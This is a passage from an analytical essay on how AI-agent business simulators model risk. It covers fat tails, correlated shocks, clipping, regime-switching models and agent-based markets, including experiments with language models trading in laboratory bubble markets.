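Here g is the growth rate, m its mean and s its standard deviation. The chance that a company's growth rate falls at least k standard deviations below the mean is ½ exp(−√2 k). For k = 5 that is 0.00042, or about one company in 2,350 each year, compared with one in 3.5 million under the normal distribution.

Fu and colleagues (2005), in *The Growth of Business Firms*, found that the distribution is tent-shaped only in the middle and has power-law tails, which are fatter than the tent shape implies. They attribute the earlier focus on the tent shape to a shortage of data.

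Project costs can follow a similar pattern. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, studied 1,471 computing projects that went over budget by 27% on average. One project in six had an average overrun of 200%. Those projects account for more than the whole overrun, so the other five sixths must have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who had seen only a handful of projects could conclude that budgets are about right. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2022) later fitted a power law to the overruns of more than 5,000 computing projects.

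None of these studies measured monthly gross margins, so the right distribution for EnterpriseArena remains uncertain, but their results make the normal distribution a poor default.

### A five-standard-deviation month

Suppose that the monthly disturbance to a company's margin follows the same Student's t distribution. In its standard form this distribution has a variance of 3, so one divides every draw by √3 to get a standard deviation of 1 and then multiplies by the standard deviation that the simulator uses. The probability that a month is at least k standard deviations below the mean is then:

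P(k) = 1/2 − (1/π) × [arctan(k) + k/(1 + k²)]

For k = 5, arctan(5) is 1.3734 and 5/26 is 0.1923. Their sum divided by π is 0.4984, which leaves a probability of 0.0016. The normal distribution gives 0.00000029, or 2.9 in 10 million. The difference is easier to grasp as an average waiting time:

| Fall of at least | Normal distribution | Student's t, same standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | 3.7 years | 4.1 years |
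| 3 standard deviations | 62 years | 12 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 290,000 years | 51 years |
| 10 standard deviations | about 10^22 years | 400 years |

With the normally distributed noise that EnterpriseArena uses now, a 132-month run has a 1 in 26,000 chance of containing at least one five-standard-deviation fall in a given indicator. Under Student's t, the chance of such a fall is 0.0016 in any month and 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^132, or 19%, over the whole run. About ten in every 50 full-length runs would then include one, whereas thousands of runs with the present noise would probably not produce any.

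### When everything fails together

A fatter tail for each indicator would not be enough, because EnterpriseArena draws the disturbances to its indicators separately. Suppose that each of four indicators has a 5% chance of a bad month. If they are independent, the chance that all four are bad in the same month is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625

If four economic indicators are independent and each has a 5% chance of a bad month, all four will be bad together about once in 13,000 years. Now suppose the economy is in recession 10% of the time, and each indicator has a 41% chance of a bad month in a recession and a 1% chance otherwise. Each indicator still has a bad month 5% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05. But the chance that all four are bad together is now about 0.1 × 0.41⁴, or 0.0028, which is once in 30 years. A designer who checks each indicator separately against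 real data would find nothing wrong with the independent version, although it makes these months about 450 times too rare.

Plerou and colleagues showed the effect with real shares. They found that a stock index has about the same tail exponent as a single share, even though it averages hundreds of companies and its returns would be close to normal if those companies moved independently. When they shuffled the order of each company's returns, which kept each company's distribution but broke the links between companies, the resulting index quickly approached the normal curve.

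Stanley and colleagues found that the spread of company growth rates shrinks slowly as companies get larger, roughly as sales to the power −0.15. Companies with 1,000 times the sales of others therefore have about a third of the spread. If large companies were collections of independent small ones, they would have about one thirty-second of the spread.

Unemployment, the link between borrowers that EnterpriseArena leaves out, can make far larger jumps than Gaussian noise would produce. Taleb's textbook *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives weekly new US jobless claims as an example of a series that looked tractable until the pandemic. One observation in April 2020 raised the kurtosis of the changes in claims from 8 to more than 550. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

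### What clipping removes

Simulators also limit how far a value can go. Some limits are harmless, since nobody can collect less than 0% of a debt. But EnterpriseArena doesn't let the collection rate fall below 85%, only three standard deviations below its usual 97%, so the rate would stay at or above 85% even if the Gaussian noise were replaced with noise that produces extreme values more often.

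If Student's t replaced the normal distribution there, with the same standard deviation of 4 points, the share of full-length runs with a month at the minimum would rise from about 17% to about 60%, but the collection rate in the worst month would still be 85%. Without the minimum, months more than three standard deviations below the mean would have an average collection rate of about 79%, and the rate would fall below 57% once in 400 years. With a normal distribution, such months average only 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, so a designer who tests the minimum with Gaussian noise will find that it has almost no effect.

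The cap on the competitor's product improvements in CEO-Bench cuts off a long tail in the same way.

### Why a short record does not reveal the tail

A designer can't easily avoid choosing a curve by estimating the tail from a real company's books, because ten years of monthly accounts contain only 120 observations. That is plenty for estimating an average but very few for estimating extremes.

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of the extra data that fat tails demand. Let M(n) be the average absolute distance of a sum of n independent draws from its expected value. The measure κ (kappa) describes how fast this distance grows:

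M(n) = M(1) × n^(1/(2 − κ))

For the normal distribution κ is 0, so M(n) grows with the square root of n. The errors partly cancel, and the average becomes more reliable with more draws. The closer κ is to 1, the less the errors cancel. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a κ of 0.29 for two draws and 0.19 for 30. Taleb concludes that it takes 120 observations from this distribution to estimate a mean as reliably as 30 from a normal one, and 543 from a one-tailed distribution with the same tail exponent.

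These two numbers look too high. Taleb compares distributions with the same average absolute deviation, which gives the Student's t 1.57 times the variance of the normal. So about 47 observations (30 × 1.57) are enough. Putting his κ of 0.19 into the definition gives 45. The 120 comes from an approximation he uses instead of the definition.

The shortage of data is much worse for the tail itself. If the Student's t curve is right, a five-standard-deviation fall has a probability of 0.0016 per month, and 82% of ten-year records contain none, compared with practically all of them if the normal curve is right. A ten-year record without such a fall is therefore almost no evidence about which curve is right, although the fall is more than 5,000 times as likely under the Student's t curve. Even under that curve, the designer would need about 154 years of accounts from an unchanged company for a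 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Even a long record gives an unstable estimate of kurtosis when a few days dominate it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* attributes about 80% of the kurtosis of the US stock market from 1952 to 2008 to the 1987 crash alone. The most extreme day in a normally distributed sample of 10,000 days would typically contribute less than 1%. The estimate therefore depends on whether the period includes the crash. *Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling* (Cramer and Trimborn, 2019) reports that the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the S&P 500 was 27 for 1980 to 2018 but only 8 for 1998 to 2018, even though the shorter period includes the 2008 financial crisis. The estimated tail exponent changed less, from 2.9 to 2.6, so it is a better calibration target than kurtosis, ideally with data from many companies.

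### Do monthly steps smooth out the extremes?

Designers of monthly simulators can reasonably argue that Gaussian noise should be less wrong for monthly steps than for daily ones. A month's result is the sum of many days, good and bad days partly cancel, and sums of independent quantities with finite variance approach the normal distribution. Cont calls this effect aggregational Gaussianity.

The market data partly support this. Gopikrishnan and colleagues found that S&P 500 returns keep their cubic tail over periods of up to about four days, then slowly approach a normal distribution. For single companies, the change begins at about 16 days. But in the study by Plerou and colleagues, the tail of gains clearly converged while the tail of losses, which can bankrupt a company, appeared not to.

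Theory also gives a reason to expect the normal distribution to underestimate extreme monthly losses. If a month consists of 21 independent trading days, each following the Student's t distribution, its standard deviation is √21, or about 4.6, times that of a day. A five-standard-deviation fall over the month therefore equals 23 daily standard deviations. With a cubic tail, a loss this large usually comes from one very bad day rather than many moderately bad ones, so its probability is about 21 times that of an equally large loss on a single day. Such a month occurs roughly once in 200 years, compared with once in 51 years when the monthly disturbance itself followed Student's t. Adding up independent days thus makes extreme months rarer, but the normal distribution still makes them more than 1,000 times too rare.

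Daily returns are not independent either. When Gopikrishnan and colleagues shuffled the one-minute returns of the S&P 500, sums of the shuffled returns became normal much faster than sums of the real ones. In real markets, turbulent days cluster together, so there are fewer calm days to dilute them. The index's one-day crash in October 1987 was a fall of more than 20 standard deviations. Over the whole month, it fell by almost 22%, about five standard deviations for a month, which the normal distribution still predicts only once in 290,000 years.

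Statistical tests on monthly returns support the same conclusion, though none is decisive. In *Financial Time Series* (2014), monthly returns on the Mexican stock index from 1991 to 2011 had a kurtosis of 5.3 and clearly failed a test of normality, while quarterly returns passed. But twenty years contain only about 80 quarters, and a test on so few returns can easily miss a fat tail. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* also raises the possibility that returns over longer periods may appear to have thinner tails simply because there are fewer observations. Taleb's textbook argues that S&P 500 returns don't become more normal at all over longer periods, because their monthly kurtosis is no lower than their daily kurtosis. That comparison is not very reliable if one day can account for most of the kurtosis.

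The best evidence for normal returns concerns much longer periods. In the simulations of *Long-Horizon Returns* (2017), US stock returns converge towards the normal distribution as the period grows from one year to 30. Hoang (2023) applied the same method to several kinds of asset and found that returns were normal from ten years on, with stocks converging most slowly. Both studies generate long histories by resampling past returns. If each draw is independent, resampling breaks up turbulent periods and makes convergence almost certain. Johansson (2019), in *Characterizing the tail risk of factor mimicking portfolios*, tested for dependence between returns over time and found it strong enough to prevent convergence for at least five years.

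The normal approximation may be good enough for an investor who cares only about wealth after 30 years, but a company has to pay its bills every month during that time.

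## What regime-switching models add and where they fail

A company that has to pay its bills every month is in most danger when several bad months come close together. Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation scatters bad months at random over a simulation run. A regime-switching model keeps the normal distribution but changes its mean and standard deviation whenever the economy enters a different state. Bad months then come in groups, and very bad ones become much more common. This improvement takes only a few extra parameters. The model works well for events of the size found in the records but badly for larger ones.

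### A hidden state and a transition matrix

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, set out the standard version. It has three parts:

1. A state, such as calm or crisis, which changes over time and which nobody observes directly.
2. A transition matrix, which gives the probability of each state next month for every possible state this month.
3. A separate distribution of outcomes for each state.

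Suppose an economy has the following transition matrix:

| This month | Calm next month | Crisis next month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Crisis | 10% | 90% |

In a regime-switching model where a crisis has a 10% chance of ending each month, crises last ten months on average. If calm periods last 90 months on average, the economy spends 10% of its time in crisis. *Markov Switching* (Song and Woźniak, 2020) describes such a process as having limited memory, because next month's probabilities depend only on this month's state. A crisis in its second year is therefore as likely to end next month as one that has just begun.

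Researchers have to infer the hidden state from the outcomes. Suppose monthly changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm months and 3 in a crisis, and this month's change is −3. A fall of that size is about 18 times as likely in a crisis as in a calm month, but calm months are nine times as common, so the odds of a crisis are about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The probability of a crisis next month is still 61%, because crises tend to last. Repeating this calculation for every month in the record gives the probability of the data under a given set of parameters. Hamilton's method picks the parameters that make the data most probable, an approach called maximum likelihood.

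Hamilton applied the method to US national output after the Second World War and found one state in which output grew and one in which it shrank. A typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output. This permanent loss is harsher than EnterpriseArena, where collections start afresh every month.

### Fat tails from two normal distributions

Mixing two normal distributions with the same mean produces a curve that is not normal. In the example, the overall variance is the weighted average of the two variances:

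0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.8

For a normal distribution, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is three times the fourth power of the standard deviation. The mixture therefore has an average fourth power of:

3 × (0.9 × 1⁴ + 0.1 × 3⁴) = 27

Dividing this by the square of the variance gives a kurtosis of 27 / 1.8², or 8.3, compared with 3 for a single normal distribution. So two states are enough to produce tails as fat as those common in daily share prices.

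Regimes can also make several things go wrong at once, as in the earlier example of a recession that hits four economic indicators. A simulator with independent Gaussian noise has neither property, so replacing its noise with a two-state model would be a real improvement.

The overall standard deviation is √1.8, or 1.34, so a fall of five overall standard deviations is a fall of 6.7. This practically never happens in a calm month. In a crisis month, it is a fall of only 2.24 crisis standard deviations, which has a probability of 1.27%. Since crises take up a tenth of the time, the overall probability is about 0.13%, nearly the same as the 0.16% given by the Student's t curve used earlier. The regime-switching model's problems start with larger falls.

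A fall of ten overall standard deviations is 4.5 standard deviations even in a crisis. The mixture gives it a probability of 4 in 10 million, against 2 in 10,000 for Student's t. As monthly frequencies, the two curves compare like this:

| Fall of at least | Two-state mixture | Student's t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | once in 3.8 years | once in 4.1 years |
| 3 standard deviations | once in 9 years | once in 12 years |
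| 5 standard deviations | once in 66 years | once in 51 years |
| 7 standard deviations | once in 960 years | once in 140 years |
| 10 standard deviations | once in 215,000 years | once in 400 years |

A designer with even fifty years of monthly records could not tell these curves apart, because they differ much only where there are no data. In 50 full-length runs of EnterpriseArena (6,600 months in total), Student's t would produce one or two ten-standard-deviation falls in any given indicator, while the mixture would almost certainly produce none.

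The same thing happens with any finite number of normal distributions. Far enough from the mean, nearly all the probability comes from the state with the largest standard deviation, so the tail is that of a normal curve. Share returns, by contrast, seem to follow something close to a power law out to very large moves. With daily draws, the mixture would produce a fall of 20 standard deviations, like the 1987 crash, about once in 200 quadrillion years.

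A third state with a standard deviation of 9 would push the problem further into the tail. But the designer would then have to decide how severe that state is and how often it occurs, and the record probably contains too few such months to estimate either.

### How long turbulence lasts

Regimes are also supposed to produce volatility clustering. The usual measure is the autocorrelation of absolute returns, which is the correlation between the sizes of today's move and the move k periods later, regardless of direction.

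In a two-state model this has a simple form. Let p₁₁ be the probability of staying calm and p₂₂ the probability of staying in crisis. If this month is a crisis, a crisis k months from now is more likely than if this month is calm, and the difference between the two probabilities is exactly:

(p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1)^k

In the example, the number in brackets is 0.989 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.889. The state is the only link between months, so the autocorrelation shrinks at the same rate. With the standard deviations above, it is 0.26 × 0.889^k after k months, or 0.23 after one month, 0.06 after a year and 0.015 after two years.

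This is geometric decay, which removes the same fraction every month. In real markets the autocorrelation drops fairly quickly at first and then stays at a low level for a long time. A designer can adjust p₁₁ and p₂₂ to match the early drop or the long period that follows, but a single geometric curve cannot match both.

Rydén, Teräsvirta and Åsbrink (1998), in *Stylized facts of daily return series and the hidden Markov model*, were the first to test these models thoroughly against such patterns. They divided about 17,000 daily S&P 500 returns into ten subperiods and fitted a model with normally distributed states to each. The model reproduced most of the patterns quite well. Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026), in *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, say that the slow decay was the exception and that this failure shaped two decades of research on regime-switching models.

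Another result of the 1998 paper may matter more for simulators. Rydén and colleagues found that the estimated parameters sometimes varied considerably from one subperiod to the next. Some variation is inevitable with subperiods of around seven years, but two designers who calibrated their simulators on different subperiods of the same index could end up with very different markets.

Bulla and Bulla (2006) addressed the slow decay with a semi-Markov model, which specifies directly how long each state tends to last instead of giving it a constant chance of ending. According to Alswaidan and colleagues, this restored the fit but made the model much more complicated.

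Haidinger and Warnung (2012), in *Risk Measures in a Regime Switching Model Capturing Stylized Facts*, kept the ordinary two-state chain and gave each state a fat-tailed distribution. They fitted the model jointly to four European and commodity indices and penalised any mismatch with the observed autocorrelations. For the German share index DAX, the decay in the model's autocorrelations matched the real decay fairly well. Because they had fitted the model to this decay, the match shows only that two states can come close over the lags they checked. The model also needed 38 parameters, which they estimated from about four years of data.

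### A 2026 test with four kinds of distribution

Alswaidan and colleagues argue that the early failures came more from the distributions inside the states than from the decay. They fitted their models to 2,516 trading days of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from January 2014 to January 2024, and tested them on the following 572 days, up to April 2026.

The study compared four families of distribution for the states: the normal, Student's t, the Laplace (the tent-shaped curve known from company growth rates) and the generalised error distribution. The last has an extra parameter that sets how fat its tails are, and it includes the normal and the Laplace as special cases. On data held back from fitting, models with six states predicted no better than models with three, and models with 18 predicted worse.

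They then generated 1,000 artificial price histories from each model. The table compares these with the real prices and with several simpler methods. The memory error is the average gap between real and simulated autocorrelations of absolute returns, at lags from one day to one year. The last two columns give the share of artificial histories whose distribution of returns did not differ significantly from the real one in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

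| Method | Excess kurtosis (real value 7.68) | Memory error | Passed, 2014–2024 | Passed, 2024–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three normal states | 3.83 | 0.046 | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Three Student's t states | 4.68 | 0.053 | 91.9% | 82.1% |
| Three Laplace states | 5.24 | 0.053 | 80.5% | 63.6% |
| Three generalised error states | 5.45 | 0.053 | 90.3% | 78.4% |
| Semi-Markov, three normal states | 3.46 | 0.063 | 98.4% | 91.0% |
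| Past days drawn at random | 7.55 | 0.063 | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| Independent Laplace draws | 2.96 | 0.063 | 98.2% | 86.3% |
| Independent normal draws | 0.00 | 0.063 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GARCH with Student's t | 15.13 | 0.032 | 57.3% | 80.8% |

Regime-switching models do much better than plain Gaussian noise. More than 90% of the histories from a model with three normal states passed for the ten years of fitting data, while none of the 1,000 Gaussian histories did. The three-state model has only 12 parameters, and a designer can read off how volatile each state is and how long it lasts. Anyone whose simulator still uses independent Gaussian noise has good reason to switch.

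The three-state models still produce too little kurtosis. Replacing normal states with Student's t closes about a fifth of the gap, and using the generalised error distribution closes about two fifths. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the real kurtosis runs from about 2.2 to 12.4, which includes the values from all four of these models.

A mixture of three normal distributions can reach the observed kurtosis, although Alswaidan and colleagues say it cannot, however one adjusts it. The two-state example above already has an excess kurtosis of 5.3 (8.3 minus 3), and this would rise to 15.5 if the crisis state had a standard deviation of 5 and took up 2% of the time. Their model probably falls short because of how it was fitted. The parameters are chosen by maximum likelihood, to make the whole record as probable as possible, and a handful of extreme days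 among 2,500 others has little effect on the fit.

A designer can fit a regime-switching model by the standard method, see a good match overall and still have too few extremes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would not reveal this, because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is nearly always close to the middle. A high pass rate is therefore almost no evidence about the tail.

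### More states, but hardly more memory

With more than two states, the autocorrelation of absolute returns is usually a sum of geometric terms:

ρ(k) = a₂λ₂^k + a₃λ₃^k + … + a_Kλ_K^k

Here K is the number of states, each λ is a decay rate that follows from the transition matrix, and each a is the weight of that rate. A model with K states has at most K − 1 terms. With enough terms, it can combine fast and slow decay and imitate the pattern in real markets over a limited range of lags.

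Alswaidan and colleagues found that their models made little use of this freedom. With 18 states there could be 17 decay rates, but a single one accounted for 93.6% of the first day's autocorrelation in SPY and 76% for the typical stock in a larger group. The memory error hardly changed between 3 and 21 states. They conclude that the choice of distribution matters more than the limit on the number of terms, which is not what holds the models back.

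The first half of this conclusion holds for their data, but it does not show that the models have the right memory. In the model with three normal states, the main term of the autocorrelation shrinks by 4.7% per trading day, so the autocorrelation falls from about 0.28 after one day to 0.11 after 20 days and 0.02 after 60. The four ordinary three-state models in the table have a memory error of about 0.05, only 15% to 26% lower than that of methods with no memory.

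The GARCH model halved the error. In GARCH models, today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and on the size of yesterday's move, so volatility can take any value instead of jumping between a few levels. A version combining GARCH with three regimes had the lowest error in the main comparison, 0.028. Both GARCH models did worse than the plain three-state models at matching the overall distribution of returns in the fitting period.

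The simplest method in the table, drawing past days at random, matched that distribution best and came closest to the real kurtosis. But it loses all clustering and can never produce a day worse than the worst one on record. The semi-Markov model also passed more often than the ordinary three-state models, but its memory error was as large as with random draws. The fitted model spent almost all its time in a single calm state. So the test did not confirm the advantage that Bulla and Bulla found. However, a variant with 18 states and a different rule for how long each state lasts did no worse than the model with three normal states.

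### Forecasting bad days

Unlike random draws from the past, a regime-switching model can raise its estimate of risk when a crisis seems to have begun. Risk managers express such estimates as value-at-risk, the loss that should be reached or exceeded on only a given share of days, such as about one day in twenty for a 5% value-at-risk.

Alswaidan and colleagues updated the probability of each state every day and used the resulting mixture to calculate the next day's value-at-risk. Over the 572 test days, losses should exceed the 5% value-at-risk about 29 times and the 1% value-at-risk about six times. With three states, each with normally distributed returns, losses exceeded these levels 35 and nine times. Both results passed a test of whether such losses are too frequent or too clustered. A fixed threshold failed that test because the losses exceeding it clustered in turbulent periods.

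This pass is weak evidence at the 1% level, because so few breaches are expected that the test would detect moderate clustering only 43% of the time. Two rival forecasting methods did about equally well at the 5% level. A more sensitive test rejected both at the 1% level, while the three-state model narrowly passed.

The researchers repeated the exercise six times, each time fitting to five years of data and testing on the next year. Of 24 combinations of year, number of states and risk level, 19 passed. Four of the five failures were in 2020, the year when a risk manager would have most needed reliable forecasts. Losses went beyond the 1% risk level on 16 days that year, instead of the expected two or three.

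Too few breaches are also a sign of a bad model. In Haidinger and Warnung's model of the DAX, losses breached the 5% level on 29 of 999 days, when about 50 were expected. They regard this as strong support for the model, but their test only checks for too many breaches. A shortfall this large would be very unlikely if the model were right. A bank may not mind the extra caution, but a simulator with the same flaw would produce bad days too often.

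### When the future contains a new state

Alswaidan and colleagues also applied their method to a fund that holds gold. The model passed easily for the years used to fit it. Between 2024 and 2026, the fund's price rose from about $200 to $300, a rise unlike anything in the preceding ten years, and none of the artificial histories passed for that period. Refitting the model every quarter to the latest five years of data raised the pass rate to only 2.5%.

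Models of shares broke down in similar ways. With three normal states, the pass rate was 7.2% for 2020 and 0.8% for 2022, when US interest rates began to rise quickly. None of the other methods worked well for these years either. By contrast, models fitted to 1994–2004 generated too many extreme days for the unusually calm period from 2004 to 2006, so their pass rate was 3% to 5%.

Refitting helps when conditions change and stay changed for a while. In a group of 30 large US companies, quarterly refitting raised the median pass rate from 69% to 85%. For the drug maker Eli Lilly, the pass rate of an 18-state version rose from 7.6% to 83.7%. But the rate for Disney fell from 96.4% to 48.4%, because a window of only five years had dropped useful older data. Refitting also can't account for a new state until that state appears in the data, and even weekly refitting did not fix the 2020 risk forecasts.

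A simulator designer has more freedom than a forecaster and can add a state that has never occurred, such as a two-year freeze in lending, by giving it a distribution and another row and column in the transition matrix. But the designer would again have to guess the new state's severity and frequency. EnterpriseArena does not allow even this addition, because it follows a fixed path of eleven historical years.

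### Transition rates from a handful of recessions

Even states that are in the record may have appeared only a few times. *Markov Regime Switching Models*, a set of lecture slides from Nova SBE, re-estimates a two-state model on the output data that Hamilton used, which run from the early 1950s to the mid-1980s and include about seven American recessions.

The estimates imply that a recession has a 31% chance of ending each quarter, so the average recession lasts about three quarters. The 95% confidence interval for this chance runs from 12% to 60%, which means the data are compatible with average lengths between 1.7 and 8.2 quarters.

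This makes a large difference to a company with limited cash. With the central estimate, 5% of recessions last longer than two years. At one end of the interval, fewer than 0.1% do, and at the other end, 35% do. An agent that kept enough cash for two years of recession would look needlessly cautious in a simulation where longer recessions are that rare, but would run out of money in about a third of recessions in a simulation where they are that common.

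Knowing the exact dates of all seven recessions would not help much, because the estimate of their average length would still have a standard error of nearly a third of its value. Financial crises as severe as that of 2008 are even rarer, so a designer may have only one or two to work with. A sensible precaution is to run the benchmark with several transition matrices from the confidence interval and check whether the ranking of agents changes.

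### Regimes that don't respond to the agent

In the standard model, the state changes at random and is exogenous, meaning that nothing the company or its customers do affects it. This is realistic for a vending machine, because its prices won't cause a recession. It is less realistic for a large lender that stops lending or an investor who has to sell a large holding quickly, because these actions can affect the state.

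Song and Woźniak describe endogenous regime-switching models as a promising development. These models tie the state to their own random disturbances, so an unusually bad month can make a crisis more likely. In a later survey of the field, Hamilton also notes that regime changes may come from tipping points. Neither idea by itself lets an agent's decisions affect the state. The designer has to make the transition probabilities depend on the agent's actions, for example by raising the chance of a crisis after heavy selling.

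Price records can't establish how strong this effect should be for an agent that has never traded in that market. The effect could be especially large if many copies of the same agent trade at once. If each copy sells when its estimated probability of a crisis passes 50%, an exogenous model lets them all sell at the going price, but in a real market their combined selling could cause a crash.

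## Simulated markets in which traders interact

An agent-based model simulates individual traders, which may follow simple rules or be language models. The designer specifies how each trader makes forecasts and places orders, and a market mechanism turns the orders into a price. The traders react to that price in the next round. Booms and crashes can then come from the traders' behaviour, whereas the designer of a regime-switching model has to decide how severe a crisis is and how often one begins. An AI agent under test can join the same market, where its orders move the price and the other traders respond.

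### A crash without bad news

William Brock and Cars Hommes published one of the best-known models of this kind in 1998. Its traders choose between two ways of forecasting and tend to move to whichever has recently earned more. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, use the same kind of price rule in an experiment with language models (Hommes is one of the researchers):

today's price = (average forecast of the next price + dividend) / (1 + interest rate)

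In their experiment the dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%. If everyone forecasts a price of 60, today's price is 63 / 1.05, which is also 60. This is the share's fundamental value, the price that its dividends justify. With these numbers, one round of the Brock and Hommes model could go like this:

1. Value traders forecast that the price will return to 60. Trend followers expect any gap between the price and 60 to widen, and forecast a gap 1.08 times as large as the last one they saw.
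2. The market sets the price. If a share n of the traders follow the trend, the new gap is n × 1.08 / 1.05 times the old one. The gap shrinks if fewer than about 97% of traders follow the trend. If all of them do, it grows by 2.9%.
3. Traders compare the recent profits of the two methods. Value traders also have to pay for research.
4. Some traders switch. The new share of trend followers is n = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the profit of trend followers minus that of value traders, and β measures how readily traders switch.

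Suppose β is very large, so nearly everyone uses the more profitable method, and the price starts at 61. Research isn't worth its cost when the price is this close to 60, so nearly everyone follows the trend and the gap grows by 2.9% a round.

However, holding the share earns less than collecting interest. At a price of 70, an investor gives up 3.50 in interest to receive a dividend of 3, so the price would have to rise by 0.50, or 5% of the gap between price and value, to make up the difference. It rises by less, so value traders profit by betting against the share. Their profit grows with the square of the gap, because both their bets and their profit per share grow in proportion to it.

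If this profit covers the cost of research once the gap reaches 20, the boom lasts about 106 rounds. Then nearly everyone switches and the price drops from 80 to 60 in a single round, a fall about 35 times as large as the biggest one-round rise before it. Research no longer pays at that price, so the trend followers return, and a small disturbance is enough to start the next boom or slump.

Price changes in this market would have a very fat tail, with hundreds of tiny moves and an occasional 25% crash, although no outside shock was nearly that large. The numbers were chosen to make the crash dramatic. If traders switch less readily, the price may swing more gently or settle some distance from 60. In 1999, Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi built a more elaborate model in which traders also copy one another. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points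 out that this model reproduces both fat tails and clustered volatility.

The share of trend followers affects how prices behave, as the hidden state does in a regime-switching model. Unlike the hidden state, this share depends on profits and prices, so an agent that sells heavily can help start a crash.

### Fat tails from traders who ignore the market

Exchanges don't publish the strategy behind each order, so a designer can't look up the right mix of traders. Researchers instead check simulated prices and orders against the stylised facts.

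Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, did this for ABIDES, an open-source simulator of a stock exchange. Its traders send orders to the exchange, which keeps unfilled offers to buy and sell in an order book and replies after a realistic delay.

The researchers tried two populations of traders. One had 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, who arrive at random and have a noisy estimate of the share's value but ignore the order book. The other had 50 of these, 24 trend followers, 25 traders who use recent orders to estimate which prices will be accepted, and one market maker, who constantly offers to buy and sell. The real data were one-minute returns of US shares from 2011 and a month of orders for JPMorgan shares from 2019.

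| Pattern in real markets | Result in ABIDES |
| --- | --- |
| Heavy tails that become thinner over longer periods | Matched by both populations, more closely by the mixed one |
| Volatility clustering that fades with time | Matched in general shape |
| Spread in the number of orders per five minutes | Matched in general shape |
| Past returns hardly predict the direction of the next | Missed by both |
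| Heavier trading when prices move more | Neither reproduced the real pattern of correlations |
| Busiest trading at the opening and close | Reversed in the mixed population |
| Time between orders | Far too many gaps close to zero in the mixed population |

Zero-intelligence traders can't panic and don't copy anyone, yet their market had heavy tails. Heavy tails in a simulator's prices are therefore no evidence that its traders behave like people. A simulator's failure to reproduce a pattern found in real markets can matter more. For example, if past returns predict future ones in the simulator but not in reality, a trading agent can earn money from a flaw in the program.

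Vyetrenko and colleagues think that reproducing herding will require simulated traders that learn and adapt to one another. Language models are an obvious candidate, since they can take in a price history and revise their decisions.

### Language models in a human experiment

In 1988 Vernon Smith and colleagues showed that people create bubbles in laboratory markets even when they have all the information they need to value the asset. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues ran a later version of this experiment with both language models and people. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest a round, and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend is 0.7, and 0.7 / 0.05 is also 14, so a share is worth 14 in every round.

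Each of six models traded in three markets, with 20 copies of that model as the traders. Another 19 markets had human traders. The average squared distance between the price and 14 was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.79 for GPT-4o and 26.4 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate model. It was 429.8 for the average price across the human markets. The typical distance was therefore about 0.7 units for Claude's markets, 5 for GPT-3.5's and 21 for the human average.

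The models also failed in different ways. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5 produced a steady rise without a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. When all six models traded together, two of three markets stayed near 14 and the third had a bubble. Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use language models to imitate human traders or to pilot human experiments.

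A year later, Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a very similar market with three practice rounds and 20 real ones. They tested 14 models. On average, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, as in human experiments. Traders expected recent price rises to continue. They were also more likely to sell shares that had gained in value, a human habit known as the disposition effect, but only by about four or five percentage points.

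Models differed widely, which the average price curve doesn't show. In markets with a single model, six of the 14 models had an average squared error below 1, so they priced the share almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 70B had an error of 113.8 and GPT-4o Mini one of 106. Even Llama's prices were typically only about 11 units from the correct price of 14, half the average distance for humans in the earlier study. Some models therefore produce bubbles, but smaller ones than people do, and the two papers differ more in how they describe the evidence than in the evidence itself.

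Ouyang and Sui also changed the traders' instructions. The average price seems to have been 17.0 with the normal prompt, 22.3 when the prompt told traders to chase momentum and 15.4 when it told them not to. (The table does not label its figures as prices, but no other reading fits well.) A prompt that encouraged loss aversion lowered the price to 14.1, almost exactly the right value, so adding a human bias can make a simulated market calmer.

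### Fifteen models, fifteen forecasting habits

Saxena and colleagues recreated a different human experiment, which Hommes and others published in 2008. Six participants forecast the price of a share for 50 rounds, and the rule given above turns their forecasts into the actual price. Nobody buys or sells. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one off by seven or more earns nothing. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can work out the share's value of 60, but they don't know the price rule. The program rejects forecasts above 1,000.

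The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. In markets where all six forecasters used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, and three others kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven had no bubbles, but most of their forecasters made systematic errors. The table shows the human results and a selection of models:

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds for the price to halve |
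| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
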